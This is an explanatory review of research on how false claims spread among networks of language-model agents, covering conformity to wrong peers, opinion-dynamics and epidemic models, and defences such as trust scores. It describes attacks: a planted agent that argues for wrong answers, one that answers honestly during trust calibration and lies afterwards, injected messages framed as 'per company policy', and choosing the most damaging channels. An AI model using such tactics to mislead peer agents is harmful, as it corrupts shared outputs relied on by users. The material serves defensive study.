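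A confident tone does not seem to make agents more persuasive. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, four wrong peers who stated their answer plainly overturned 22.8% of correct MMLU answers. The figure fell to 18.6% when the peers expressed great certainty and rose to 24.9% when they gave a one-line reason.

Labels influence models whether or not they carry information about the question. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models followed an endorsement more readily as the endorser's stated rank rose, for example from medical student to board-certified physician, even when the endorsed answer was wrong. Models built to reason at length were about as susceptible as others. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found that a stated track record swayed models more than professional status did. This preference is sensible if the record is real, but an attacker can invent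 a record as easily as a title.

Even a meaningless group label can affect how often a model conforms to peers who are wrong. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to "Group Blue". The models conformed to seven wrong peers 16.4% of the time when the peers were also Blue, 4.2% when the peers were Green, and 13.3% when there were no labels.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that agreement among peers mattered more than authority. When the peers were divided, giving one of them a title such as "research director" raised the share of right answers that turned wrong from 15.6% to 20.6%. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer and none had a title, the share was 62.9%.

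*Belief in Authority* (2026) attributes much of authority's effect in conversation to two tendencies: the agent in the authoritative role holds its position, and the ordinary agents agree too easily. If so, an agent without a title could have the same influence just by holding its position.

### The stubborn-neighbours model

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, studied exactly this danger, using a model of opinion change that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Let *b*ᵢ(*t*) be agent *i*'s belief in the false claim after round *t*, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and let *s*ᵢ be the agent's first view. In each round the belief becomes

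*b*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *γ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*ᵢ)*α*ᵢ*b*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *γ*ᵢ)(1 − *α*ᵢ) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)

An agent's new belief is a weighted average of its first view, its current belief and its neighbours' beliefs. Stubbornness, *γ*ᵢ, is the weight on the first view. Resistance, *α*ᵢ, divides the remaining weight between the current belief and the neighbours' beliefs. The trust weights *w*ᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, set each neighbour's share of the neighbours' influence. An agent is persuasive if its neighbours give it a large *w*, so persuasiveness has no symbol of its own.

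Take a route planner that starts at 0 and an attacker that never moves from 1. If the planner gives weight 0.3 to its own first view and 0.7 to the attacker, with no resistance, its belief becomes

0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.7

and stays there. Without stubbornness, the planner would end up at 1, and resistance would only delay it. With *α* at 0.9, for example, the planner moves a tenth of the remaining distance each round and reaches 0.65 after ten rounds. The same holds for whole groups. If nobody else has any stubbornness, one agent that never moves eventually wins over everyone connected to it.

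The formula contains no acceptance threshold, but a gradual change in the planner's belief can still change its action abruptly. Suppose the planner trusts ten neighbours equally and acts on whatever it considers more likely than not. If *k* of them are certain that the bridge is closed and the rest are certain that it is open, the planner's belief in the closure is 0.07*k*, which first exceeds one half when *k* is 8. If the planner gave most of its trust to a single neighbour, that neighbour could be enough to change its action.

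The attacker's position also affects the result. Suppose six agents, including the attacker, have the same weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and each trusts all its neighbours equally. If the attacker is the hub of a star, the other five hear only the attacker and settle at 0.7. In a mesh, each honest agent also hears the four other honest agents, so they settle at about 0.32. If the attacker is at the edge of a star, its claim reaches the others only through an honest hub, and the five honest agents average about 0.18.

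### The model's test on real agents

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four, six or eight agents, each including one attacker instructed to defend a random wrong answer. The experiments used six language models, 100 everyday reasoning questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a task. The agents exchanged messages for ten rounds and stated in each round how likely they thought each option was. The researchers fitted the formula to these stated beliefs afterwards; the agents did not calculate anything with it.

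The formula explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and the task. A formula with adjustable weights can fit a short series fairly easily, so forecasts are a better test. When the researchers fitted the weights using only the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, the formula still explained 77% to 97% of the variation. It worked least well for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest model, whose beliefs moved more erratically.

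To measure the harm, they took the questions that a group answered correctly without an attacker and counted how many honest agents switched to a wrong answer when one was added. In groups of six, an attacker at the hub of a star succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 33% in a mesh and 24% at the edge of a star. This order matches the theory's prediction and held across the model families.

Making the honest agents more persuasive and more stubborn generally reduced the attacker's success, though it had little effect with Ministral-3-14B. Adding honest agents also helped, but it could not fully offset the effect of having the attacker at the hub.

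The attacker only argues with the other agents, so it needs no technical break-in. As Abedini explains in idw's science-news article *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), it "neither takes control of the other agents nor changes their instructions". Some other attacks use instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent.

### Trust as a defence

Based on the formula, the researchers tried to reduce the weight *w* that honest agents give to the attacker. They had the system's owner test the agents on ten warm-up questions with known answers. An agent's trust score was its accuracy squared, so 80% accuracy gave a score of 0.64. The owner attached the scores to the agents' messages and told recipients to follow the most trusted peers instead of a simple majority.

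Next, the researchers let the attacker answer the warm-up questions honestly and lie afterwards. They then tried updating the scores during the main task, on a random 20% of the questions. The table shows the attacker's success rate, averaged over the three network positions.

| Model | No defence | Warm-up scores | Warm-up scores, attacker honest at first | Random updates added, attacker honest at first |
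|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed scores worked well against a naive attacker but very badly against a patient one. GPT-OSS-120B was the hardest model to mislead without a defence and the easiest once the attacker had earned a good score, perhaps because it followed the instructions about trust most faithfully. Random updates reversed much of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than with no defence.

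The defence also needs questions whose answers the owner already knows. The charity could check the road agent's past reports against drivers' logs, but that would not expose an agent that reports accurately on every road except the one bridge an attacker cares about.

### The cost of ignoring peers

An agent with a stubbornness of 1 never changes its first view, so its peers can neither mislead nor correct it, and it gains nothing from the shared picture. Hussain and Nielbo measured this trade-off with two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong, and receptivity is how often it switches from a wrong answer to the right one when its peers are right.

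They tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity, all of which demanded an immediate answer. On each test, the results lay close to a single line, with receptivity falling as resistance rose. The strongest prompt from earlier research, called Reflection, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 points but lowered receptivity by 15.3 points. It therefore helps on balance only if wrong peers confront a right agent about twice as often as right peers confront a wrong one. That might be true of a group under attack, but it is unlikely in an honest group of competent agents.

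In Qu and colleagues' experiment, wrong peers also swayed models more than right peers did. With six wrong peers, 62.9% of right answers turned wrong, 47 percentage points more than with a divided group. With six right peers, 51.5% of wrong answers turned right, only 19 points more than with a divided group. The gap may arise partly because the questions a model gets wrong are harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped. Still, when these models exchange answers without reasons, they can easily do more harm than good.

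Batra and colleagues let three copies of a model debate and compared them with copies that reconsidered the same questions alone. Debate improved accuracy over a simple vote by about one percentage point in two of the three models tested, and by less in the third. It also raised the rate of unanimous wrong answers by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with reconsidering alone.

Asking an agent to think before it accepts a claim may not help, because the agent may accept the claim before it starts reasoning. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents just after they had read their peers' messages and made them answer at once. Of the agents that changed their answer in the full debate, 49% to 65%, depending on the model, already gave the new answer when interrupted. For agents that changed their answer alone, the range was 13% to 35%. Much of the reasoning that followed probably justified a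 choice the agent had already made.

Reasoning did help where it gave the agent evidence of its own. On the MMLU subjects in which models could reliably work out the answer, Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning first raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. On SimpleQA, where a model either remembers a fact or doesn't, reasoning did not improve both. The route planner faces this second kind of question. It can check a delivery schedule by redoing the arithmetic, but it can't work out whether the north bridge is open by reasoning alone.

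## How the number of links changes the spread of an error

A single wrong peer can overturn a correct answer, so one agent's mistake can spread to others. Whether the mistake then dies out or keeps spreading depends partly on how many others each agent hears from. Research on epidemics and computer viruses provides a simple condition for continued spread, which also applies to false claims if each message has a separate chance of convincing the reader. In that case, extra links help an error spread. Under threshold adoption, where an agent accepts a claim only after a large enough share of its peers have, extra links can instead hinder the spread.

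### From one mistaken agent to a growth rate

Suppose the road agent wrongly reports that the north bridge is closed. How many others it misleads depends on the adoption probability, *a*, on its number of neighbours, *d*, and on the exposure per link, *τ*, which is the average number of times it shows the claim to any one neighbour before it stops repeating it. While few agents hold the claim, the road agent misleads about

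*a* × *τ* × *d*

others. Each of them does the same in turn, so every step multiplies the number of newly misled agents by this figure, which is the reproduction number.

The product *aτ* is 0.3 for each link if, for example, an affected agent shows each neighbour the claim once and the neighbour accepts it 30% of the time. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so the reproduction number is 0.6. One mistaken agent misleads 0.6 others on average, they mislead 0.36 more, and the error dies out. In a full mesh of six agents, each has five neighbours, so the reproduction number is 1.5 and the error grows until few agents are left to mislead.

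A star needs more care, because its hub has five neighbours and its other agents have one each. Here it helps to count routes. An error that has travelled *t* steps has followed a route of *t* links. From the hub there are 5 routes of one step, 5 of two steps (out and back), 25 of three steps and 25 of four. The count grows fivefold every two steps, or by √5, about 2.24, per step on average. This long-run growth factor is the network's spectral radius, *ρ*. Where everyone has *d* neighbours, it is simply *d*. The general formula for the reproduction number *R* is therefore

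*R* = *a* × *τ* × *ρ*

The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring sign, of the table that records which agents have links to which. In the star, for example, suppose the hub has the number √5 and every other agent has the number 1. If each agent's number is replaced with the sum of its neighbours' numbers, the hub has 5 and the others have √5, so every number has grown by the same factor, √5.

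The table shows results for six agents with two-way links and a product of 0.3 per link. The last column gives the average number of agents that end up with the claim, including the one that started it, assuming each of the six is equally likely to start it.

| Topology | Spectral radius | Reproduction number | Agents affected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1.80 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| Ring | 2 | 0.60 | 1.9 |
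| Star | 2.24 | 0.67 | 1.8 |
| Mesh | 5 | 1.50 | 4.1 |

The mesh differs from the other three, but its outcomes still vary a lot. In 17% of cases no other agent accepts the first agent's claim, and in 32% all six agents end up holding it.

In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié used the same counting of routes to put an upper limit on the number of agents eventually affected. If the reproduction number *R* is below one and every agent has the same number of neighbours, one mistaken agent leads to at most 1/(1 − *R*) affected agents on average, however large the network is. For the ring, that limit is 2.5. *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) extends the threshold to a wide range of spreading models, including some in which immunity wears off. In all of them, the layout of a two-way network affects the threshold only through its spectral radius.

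### What the growth rate leaves out

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the agent before it. With six agents, no route is longer than five steps, so the spectral radius is zero. The formula then gives a reproduction number of zero whatever the adoption probability, even though an error can travel the whole length of the chain. Xie and colleagues fitted an adoption probability of 0.92 to a chain-like workflow, in which the planted error reached about 92% of the agents. At that probability, an error by the first of six agents reaches the last 66% of the time.

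According to a theorem in *Trophic structure predicts seizure propagation in brain network models* (2026), the spectral radius of a network with one-way links is zero if the links form no loops, one if they form loops that don't overlap, and more than one if loops overlap. It therefore measures whether an error can keep circulating, not how far it spreads on its first pass. *Structure and dynamical behaviour of non-normal networks* (2018) reports that small disturbances in networks with one-way links can grow strongly for a while even when the eigenvalues imply that they will fade. For example, if a coordinator instructs five agents, each of those instructs five more, and each link has a 0.3 probability of passing on an error, one mistake by the coordinator misleads an average of 1.5 agents at the next level and 2.25 at the level below, even though the spectral radius is zero.

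The formula can also overstate the danger. If the product per link in a large ring is 0.8, the reproduction number is 1.6, which suggests unlimited growth. But an agent misled by its left-hand neighbour can only pass the error to the right, because the left-hand neighbour already has it. On average, the error travels four agents in each direction and then stops, even in a ring of thousands. Draief and colleagues proved that a ring has no sudden jump to large outbreaks as long as the chance per link is below one.

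The formula also doesn't include a time limit. In Xie and colleagues' version, an error grows if the adoption probability per round, multiplied by the spectral radius, exceeds the chance that an agent drops the claim in that round. They estimate that chance at 2.5% or less, so an agent that repeated the claim every round until dropping it would do so for at least forty rounds on average. With so many exposures, almost any network with loops is above the threshold. But a real workflow may end after ten rounds, in which case how fast the error spreads matters more than whether it would eventually have died out.

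### A minimum and a maximum number of links

Removing every link between agents would limit the spread of an error most, but the agents would lose shared information that helps them get things right. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines the benefit and the danger of links in one calculation.

For the benefit, they suppose that each agent has one piece of evidence of its own and receives one from each of its *d* neighbours. That makes *m* = *d* + 1 signals, each right with probability *p*. The agent takes a majority vote and flips a coin if there is a tie. If the signals are independent, the chance that the vote is right is

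P(more than *m*/2 signals are right) + ½ P(exactly *m*/2 signals are right)

With three signals that are each right 65% of the time, the majority vote is right if all three are right (27.5%) or exactly two are (44.4%), which gives 72%. Adding a fourth signal does not improve accuracy, because it can change the result only by turning a two-to-one majority into a tie. If a fair coin breaks the tie, it corrects a wrong majority as often as it overturns a right one. The table continues the calculation.

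| Neighbours | Signals | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 3 | 72% |
| 4 | 5 | 76% |
| 8 | 9 | 83% |
| 16 | 17 | 90% |
| 31 | 32 | 96% |

A designer who wants 90% accuracy therefore has to give every agent at least 16 neighbours.

The maximum comes from the growth condition. In Niu and colleagues' model, an agent either hasn't met the claim, has received it without repeating it, is repeating it, or has rejected it and still has the correction on record. An agent that has rejected the claim can later lose the correction and become open to the claim again. Checking in advance reduces the share of agents open to the claim, rejection lowers the chance that an agent repeats it, and quick correction reduces the exposure per link. These effects multiply in the reproduction number, so correcting errors twice as fast would allow twice as many links.

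In the worked case of 32 agents, the exposure per link is 0.12. Whether any number of links can make the agents both accurate and safe depends on how readily they accept a claim.

| Chance of accepting a claim | Reproduction number with 16 neighbours | Most neighbours with a reproduction number below one | Range that meets both aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 31 (everyone) | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 24 | 16 to 24 |
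| 2/3 | 1.28 | 12 | None |

The range disappears once agents accept more than about 52% of the claims they see. Rearranging the links can't restore it, because the spectral radius of a two-way network is never smaller than the average number of neighbours. If everyone has at least 16 neighbours, the spectral radius is at least 16, and it is lowest when everyone has exactly 16. Better evidence can restore the range. If each signal were right 75% of the time, six neighbours would be enough for 90% accuracy, and even the most credulous agents in the table would have a range of 6 to 12 neighbours.

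The threshold is less sharp in simulations than in the table. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 outbreaks among 32 agents and defined a cascade as an outbreak that reached at least seven of them. With acceptance at one third, cascades followed 4.6% of initial errors when agents had 16 neighbours and 19.6% when they had 30, which gave a reproduction number of 1.2. Crossing the threshold made cascades more common, but most errors still died out.

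The accuracy figures assume that the signals are independent, but copies of one model often make the same mistakes. The two halves of the calculation also assume different behaviour. To reach 90% accuracy, an agent follows the majority of 17 signals, so one false message has little effect. In the calculation of the spread, the same message has a fixed chance of convincing the agent, whatever the other signals are. An agent that followed the majority would resist a lone error much better than the growth condition implies. A group could reasonably vote on some claims and trust a single report on others, but then the minimum and maximum number of links would apply to different claims, and the group might need different links for each.

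### Dividing a fixed number of messages

The upper limit also assumes that a new link carries as many messages as the existing ones. This is true of a group conversation, where one post reaches every member, but not of an agent that can send only a few direct messages before someone corrects it.

Suppose a mistaken agent sends three messages in total and recipients accept each with a probability of 20%. In a ring it sends 1.5 messages to each of two neighbours, and in a full mesh of six it sends 0.6 to each of five. In both cases it misleads about 0.6 agents. If *b* is the total number of messages and each neighbour gets *b*/*d* of them, the reproduction number is

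*a* × (*b*/*d*) × *d* = *a* × *b*

and the number of neighbours cancels out. Niu and colleagues proved that this holds for uneven and one-way networks too, as long as every agent has at least one recipient and all are equally ready to accept a claim. Dividing the messages differently changes who receives them but not how many there are.

The number of links still affects how an error spreads after the start. In simulations with a fixed budget and acceptance at two thirds, the reproduction number was 1.2 at every degree, but the share of errors that became cascades ranged from 16% to 28%. The formula counts a message to an agent that already holds the claim as a chance to mislead someone new, and how often such messages occur depends on the layout.

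Measurements on language models fall between the two assumptions. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, ran six agents built on three models through five rounds of discussion on 1,317 factual questions. Under attack and without a defence, the estimated reproduction number was 0.86 in a ring, where the average cascade reached 2.1 agents. It was 1.13 in a full mesh, with an average cascade of 4.8 agents, and 1.21 in a network with a few well-connected hubs, with an average of 5.6.

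If the ring's links ran both ways, its estimate of 0.86 means 0.43 per link. A mesh would have an estimate of 2.15 if the influence per link stayed the same, and 0.86 if the total influence did. The actual mesh estimate, 1.13, is closer to the second. These figures are rough because Jamshidi calculated them from a formula for adoption instead of counting whom each agent misled. But Xie and colleagues' fitted adoption probabilities show a similar decline, from 0.92 in the chain-like workflow to 0.67 in a star and 0.37 in a mesh. An agent reading five messages may give each one less weight, although other differences between the workflows could also have contributed.

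### A test with grok-4.3

Niu and colleagues also tested their growth condition on a real model. Six copies of grok-4.3 worked on 36 invented problems, each with two possible answers. The researchers gave one copy a false answer and let it spread through three networks: a ring, a network where each agent had four neighbours, and a full mesh. Each agent decided only once whether to accept the false answer, when it first arrived, and only agents that accepted it passed it on.

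| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours misled by the first agent | Share of exposed neighbours misled | Share of the other five misled in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 | 33% |

The last column comes from 12 problems on which the researchers followed the spread to its end. The number of neighbours misled at the first step rose in exact proportion to the number exposed, as the formula predicts when the influence of each link stays the same.

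The design almost guaranteed this result. Each agent could see a stated reliability for its own source, which ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 across the six agents, and a stated reliability of 0.80 for the false report. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher number and answered "unsure" when the numbers were equal. Two of the six agents had sources rated below 0.80, so one third of exposures led an agent to accept the false report. The experiment confirms that grok-4.3 can compare two numbers and that more links expose more agents, but it provides little evidence about how often the model would accept a false claim in ordinary work.

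The same design explains why the final spread stopped growing at four neighbours. Only two of the six agents could ever accept the false answer. It reached them in one step in the full mesh and sometimes needed two in the network with four neighbours, while in the ring an agent that never accepted it often blocked its path. The mesh had no susceptible agents left after the first step, so the error stopped spreading despite a reproduction number of 1.667, which would normally suggest a growing outbreak. "One third of exposures succeed" can mean that every agent has a one-in-three chance each time or that a third of agents always give in. Repeated exposure continues to increase the spread only in the first case.

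### When one wrong neighbour is not enough

In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Duncan Watts (2002) modeled threshold adoption, in which an agent accepts a claim once at least a set fraction of its neighbors have accepted it. Agents in this model keep a claim once they accept it. Watts argued that a fraction is the natural measure for decisions because each signal matters less to someone who receives many.

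The result is very different if the six delivery agents adopt an error once 40% of their neighbours hold it. In the ring, each agent has two neighbours, so one wrong neighbour is 50%. A mistaken road agent converts both its neighbours, they convert theirs, and the whole ring is wrong within three rounds. In the mesh, each agent has five neighbours, so one wrong neighbour is only 20% and no other agent changes. If two agents in the mesh start out wrong, each of the other four has two wrong neighbours out of five, which is exactly 40%, and all four change at once.

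| Topology | One agent starts out wrong | Two agents start out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | Everyone becomes wrong | Everyone becomes wrong |
| Star, hub wrong | Everyone becomes wrong | Everyone becomes wrong |
| Star, hub right | Nobody else changes | The hub changes, then everyone |
| Mesh | Nobody else changes | Everyone changes at once |

The mesh's advantage therefore depends on how often two agents are wrong together. If each agent has an independent 5% chance of starting out wrong, the ring fails 26% of the time and the mesh 3%. If the chance is 30%, the ring fails 88% of the time and the mesh 58%. The mesh also loses most of its protection if two agents read the same faulty bulletin, because they then tend to be wrong together.

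Watts worked out a growth condition for large random networks. If the threshold is *φ*, one wrong neighbour is enough to convert an agent with at most 1/*φ* neighbours. Such agents are vulnerable. At a threshold of 40%, that means agents with one or two neighbours. Early in a cascade, only vulnerable agents can accept the error, and one with *k* neighbours can pass it to *k* − 1 others. Large cascades become possible when

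Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*p*ₖ / *z* > 1

where the sum includes only vulnerable agents, *p*ₖ is the share of agents with *k* neighbours, and *z* is the average number of neighbours. The extra *k* is there because a randomly chosen link is more likely to lead to an agent that has many links.

Adding links now gives vulnerable agents more neighbours to convert, but it also makes fewer agents vulnerable. Large cascades are therefore possible only within a range of densities, which Watts called the cascade window. For a threshold of 18%, the formula gives a window of about 1 to 5.8 neighbours on average. Below it, the network is split into pieces too small for a large cascade. Above it, most agents have too many neighbours to be converted by just one.

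A network near the upper edge of the window can look safe even though a large cascade is possible. In Watts's simulations of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 neighbours, only one of a thousand trials produced a large cascade, which reached nearly the whole network. The small shock that started it looked no different from the shocks that had no effect. A record of minor, contained errors is therefore weak evidence that a dense network of such agents is safe. Watts also found that mixing agents with different thresholds widens the window, because an agent with a low threshold can be both vulnerable and well connected.

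The spread of an error depends on how the links are arranged as well as how many there are. Suppose the agents form a large ring, each is linked to the two nearest agents on either side, and an agent adopts an error when at least 40% of its neighbours hold it. One wrong agent converts nobody, because it is only one of each neighbour's four links. Two wrong agents next to each other convert the agent on each side of them, which has two wrong neighbours out of four, and the error then spreads round the entire ring. If the same number of links ran between random agents, two wrong agents would rarely share a neighbour, and the error would usually stop.

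Banerjee and Moghaddas ran simulations with 30 language-model agents that became much more likely to adopt an error once their exposure to it passed roughly a threshold level. The error reached 67% of the agents on average in a clustered ring, compared with 43% in a random network with the same average number of neighbours. When each exposure has a separate chance of passing on the error, clustering tends to slow its spread instead, because more messages go to agents that already hold it.

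### What decides whether denser means faster

The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) points out that the two rules have the same critical value, one divided by the average number of neighbours, but opposite conditions for wide spread. With an average of ten neighbours, the critical value is 10%. Under separate chances, an error spreads widely if its chance of crossing a link is above 10%, whereas under a threshold rule, a lone error spreads widely if the threshold is below 10%. Doubling the number of neighbours halves the critical value, which makes wide spread easier under separate chances and harder under a threshold rule.

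More links therefore spread an error faster if a single message can convince an agent, if new links add exposures without weakening the old ones, and if enough agents can still be convinced. A fixed message budget removes the effect of density on early growth. If agents adopt the error only when a certain share of their neighbours hold it, more links can slow it down, but only while too few agents start out wrong to meet that threshold. In a full mesh of 31 agents with a 40% threshold, 11 wrong agents convert nobody, but 12 convert everyone in one round, which is as fast as any network can spread the error.

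Language models don't follow either rule exactly. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a political post after a given number of its contacts had shared it. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared the post, the model shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, it shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, the model became more likely than not to share once about 30% of them had, or roughly six contacts. With 152 contacts, it took about 10%, or roughly fifteen. The number needed therefore rises with the number of contacts, but more slowly than a fixed fraction would require. Extra links give such agents some protection, though less than in Watts's model.

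Baumann and Starnini then ran the model in random networks of 1,000 agents. Three of the four posts needed fewer initial sharers to start a large cascade when agents had an average of five contacts than when they had an average of two. The fourth, which supported gun ownership, needed about 3% initial sharers to reach half the agents in the sparser network and 6% in the denser one. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared this post, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts. Watts's condition nearly held for this post because one contact was often enough, and the sparser network had many agents with few contacts. The model and instructions were the same throughout. The instructions told the agents to maximise engagement, so the experiment measures willingness to share a post, not belief in it.

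Limiting the links between agents can also slow agreement while making an established choice easier to overturn. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated large groups of agents that met in pairs and tried to choose the same word. The agents' choices came from records of how four language models respond to different histories of success and failure. For three of the models, groups agreed fastest when everyone could meet everyone. With agents based on the model QwQ, limiting each agent to four partners made agreement up to twelve times slower. Yet for most of the models, a minority that never changed its word could overturn an established choice more easily in a sparse network than in a fully connected one.

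## Experiments on dense and sparse networks of AI agents

Researchers have tested these predictions by changing the links in real groups of language-model agents. Some found dense networks more fragile and others found them safer, partly because they measured different kinds of damage: how fast an error spreads, how many agents hold it in the end (its final reach), or whether the group's final output is wrong. Suppose the road agent posts its false report about the north bridge in a group conversation. The other five agents may all repeat it within a minute, but the drivers will still get the right route if the booking agent checks with the depot before sending it. In a chain, the same report might take an hour to spread, but every driver might then go the wrong way.

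### Speed, reach and final output

Xie and colleagues measured all three on six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents. To measure speed and reach, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions and recorded which agents relied on it. In the two mesh frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, the error reached every agent within three messages. In the two stars, it reached all the workers at once after the hub adopted it. In the two chains, it advanced one agent at a time.

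The error's final reach differed little between frameworks. It was 100% in five of them and 89% in LangChain, which arranges its agents in a chain. Some groups included a reviewer, but this did not stop the error. However, the groups had only three or four agents, and an error has to cross just three links to get from one end of a four-agent chain to the other. The layout affected how long the error took to spread, but almost every run lasted long enough for it to finish spreading.

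Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in a message and checked whether it appeared in the final output. When the message stated the claim plainly, it appeared in at most 12% of final outputs, except for one framework on one type of task, where the figure was 47%. When the attacker added phrases such as "per company policy", the rate rose to between 85% and 100% in five of the frameworks. The exception was CrewAI, at 32% to 52% depending on the task. CrewAI and LangGraph are both star networks, but LangGraph's rate was 100% on every task. These two frameworks therefore differed far more than the chains did from the meshes, probably because they route and reuse messages differently.

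These figures can't show how often an error reaches every agent yet stays out of the final output, because the researchers planted the errors in different places. The adoption probabilities they fitted, which were highest in a chain-like workflow and lowest in a mesh, come from a separate experiment in which the "error" was a meaningless random codeword. They therefore measure how often agents repeated a string rather than how often they believed a claim. When Xie and colleagues fitted the same formula to logs of the real attacks, the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.59 in the two chains, 0.47 and 0.22 in the two stars, and 0.36 and 0.27 in the two meshes. The probabilities were again higher in chains than in meshes, but they varied widely within each layout.

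Where an error starts can matter more than how many links the network has. In the CrewAI and LangGraph star networks, an error planted at the hub reached every agent, while one planted at a worker reached an average of 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph. The stubborn-neighbours experiments also found that an attacker did the most harm at the hub. The figures for workers are oddly low, since one agent is already 25% of a group of four. Either the count leaves out the worker that received the error, or that worker often didn't use it. The second explanation is plausible in LangGraph, where a worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it.

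### One bad agent or one bad message

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested density more directly. Six copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model, took different roles and answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The agents answered in a fixed order, each reading the answers of the earlier agents linked to it. The researchers began with every possible link and removed links at random until only a chain was left.

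At each density they made one agent give a wrong answer to 500 questions that the group normally got right, and counted how often this made the group's final answer wrong. They also ran the experiment in reverse, giving one agent the correct answer to 500 questions that the group normally got wrong.

An injected error had the most influence in the fully linked network and up to 19% less in the chain. Full linking also raised the influence of an injected correct answer by 10.5%. The group's ordinary accuracy was highest between these two extremes. Shen and colleagues attribute this to a balance between blocking errors and passing on insights. An earlier study, *NetSafe* (2024), also reported that highly connected networks spread attacks more easily.

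The 19% probably understates the effect of density because of how Shen and colleagues defined influence. If *f*ᵢ is the chance that changing agent *i*'s answer changes the group's, and *d*ᵢ is the agent's number of links, the influence in a group of *N* agents is

(1/*N*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ/√*d*ᵢ

The square root is meant to offset the natural advantage of well-connected agents. In a full network of six, every agent has five links, so the square root reduces each *f*ᵢ to 45% of its value. In a chain, it reduces the average agent's *f*ᵢ only to about 80%. If all six agents had the same chance of changing the final answer, removing this weighting would make an injected error about 2.2 times as influential in the full network as in the chain, and an injected correct answer about 2.0 times as influential. Whether full linking helped would then depend on how often agents are right.

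Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, got the opposite result. Their main test used a customer-service team of five agents that approves or denies requests such as refunds. One agent talks to the customer, and the others handle the database, company policy, transactions and supervision. The researchers intercepted the messages one agent sent to another and replaced them with false ones. An attack succeeded if it made the team fail a task that it otherwise got right. On average, attacks succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh.

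In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the bad agent sent its wrong answer along every outgoing link, so extra links let it reach more agents. Li and colleagues instead corrupted a single channel, which was one of 4 in the chain and one of 20 in the mesh. In the mesh, the agent that received the false message still heard directly from three others, and the sender's true message still reached all the other agents.

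A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In a five-agent chain, an agent has at most one outgoing channel, so corrupting that channel corrupts everything the agent sends. The 35% is therefore already the success rate for an attack on an agent's whole output. In the mesh, an attacker who controlled one agent would control four channels. If each had a separate 10% chance of causing a failure, the combined chance would be

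1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

which is almost the same as in the chain. The true figure could be higher, because the four recipients might confirm one another's mistake, or lower if the same tasks resist every attack. Still, the mesh's safety in this experiment may apply only to single corrupted messages and not to compromised agents. Li and colleagues' attacks on several channels at once point the same way. Across eight layouts, attacks on randomly chosen channels succeeded 35% of the time with two channels, 39% with three and 50% with five.

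Average success rates also don't show the advantage of an attacker who can choose which channel to attack. With a 35% success rate on 4 channels, about 1.4 of them would work on a typical task, compared with 2 for a 10% rate on 20 channels. The mesh has more weak channels, but they are harder to find because they make up a smaller share of the total. Successful attacks were also concentrated in certain channels. In customer service, the most dangerous fifth of the channels accounted for 59% of successful attacks.

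Position in the network alone did little to identify these channels, and what a channel carried was a much better guide. When Li and colleagues ranked channels by position, the top 10% accounted for 16.9% of successful attacks, barely more than the 15.5% for channels chosen at random. They then added two tests of how much the team relied on each channel, in which they removed the channel or blanked its messages during ordinary work. The top 10% of the new ranking accounted for 33.9% of successful attacks.

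### What each agent can see

Li and colleagues also tested a debate, in which every agent has the full question. Attacks on the debate succeeded at most 7% of the time in any layout. In customer service, each agent sees only the records its role requires, so the supervisor cannot check a false statement from the database agent. The charity's route planner likewise cannot check what it is told about the bridge.

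Access to the question can't be the whole explanation, because all of Shen and colleagues' agents had it and dense links still harmed them. An agent that has the question but can't answer it reliably can do little to catch other agents' errors. Li and colleagues changed the task as well as the information, so some of the difference between debate and customer service may come from the tasks.

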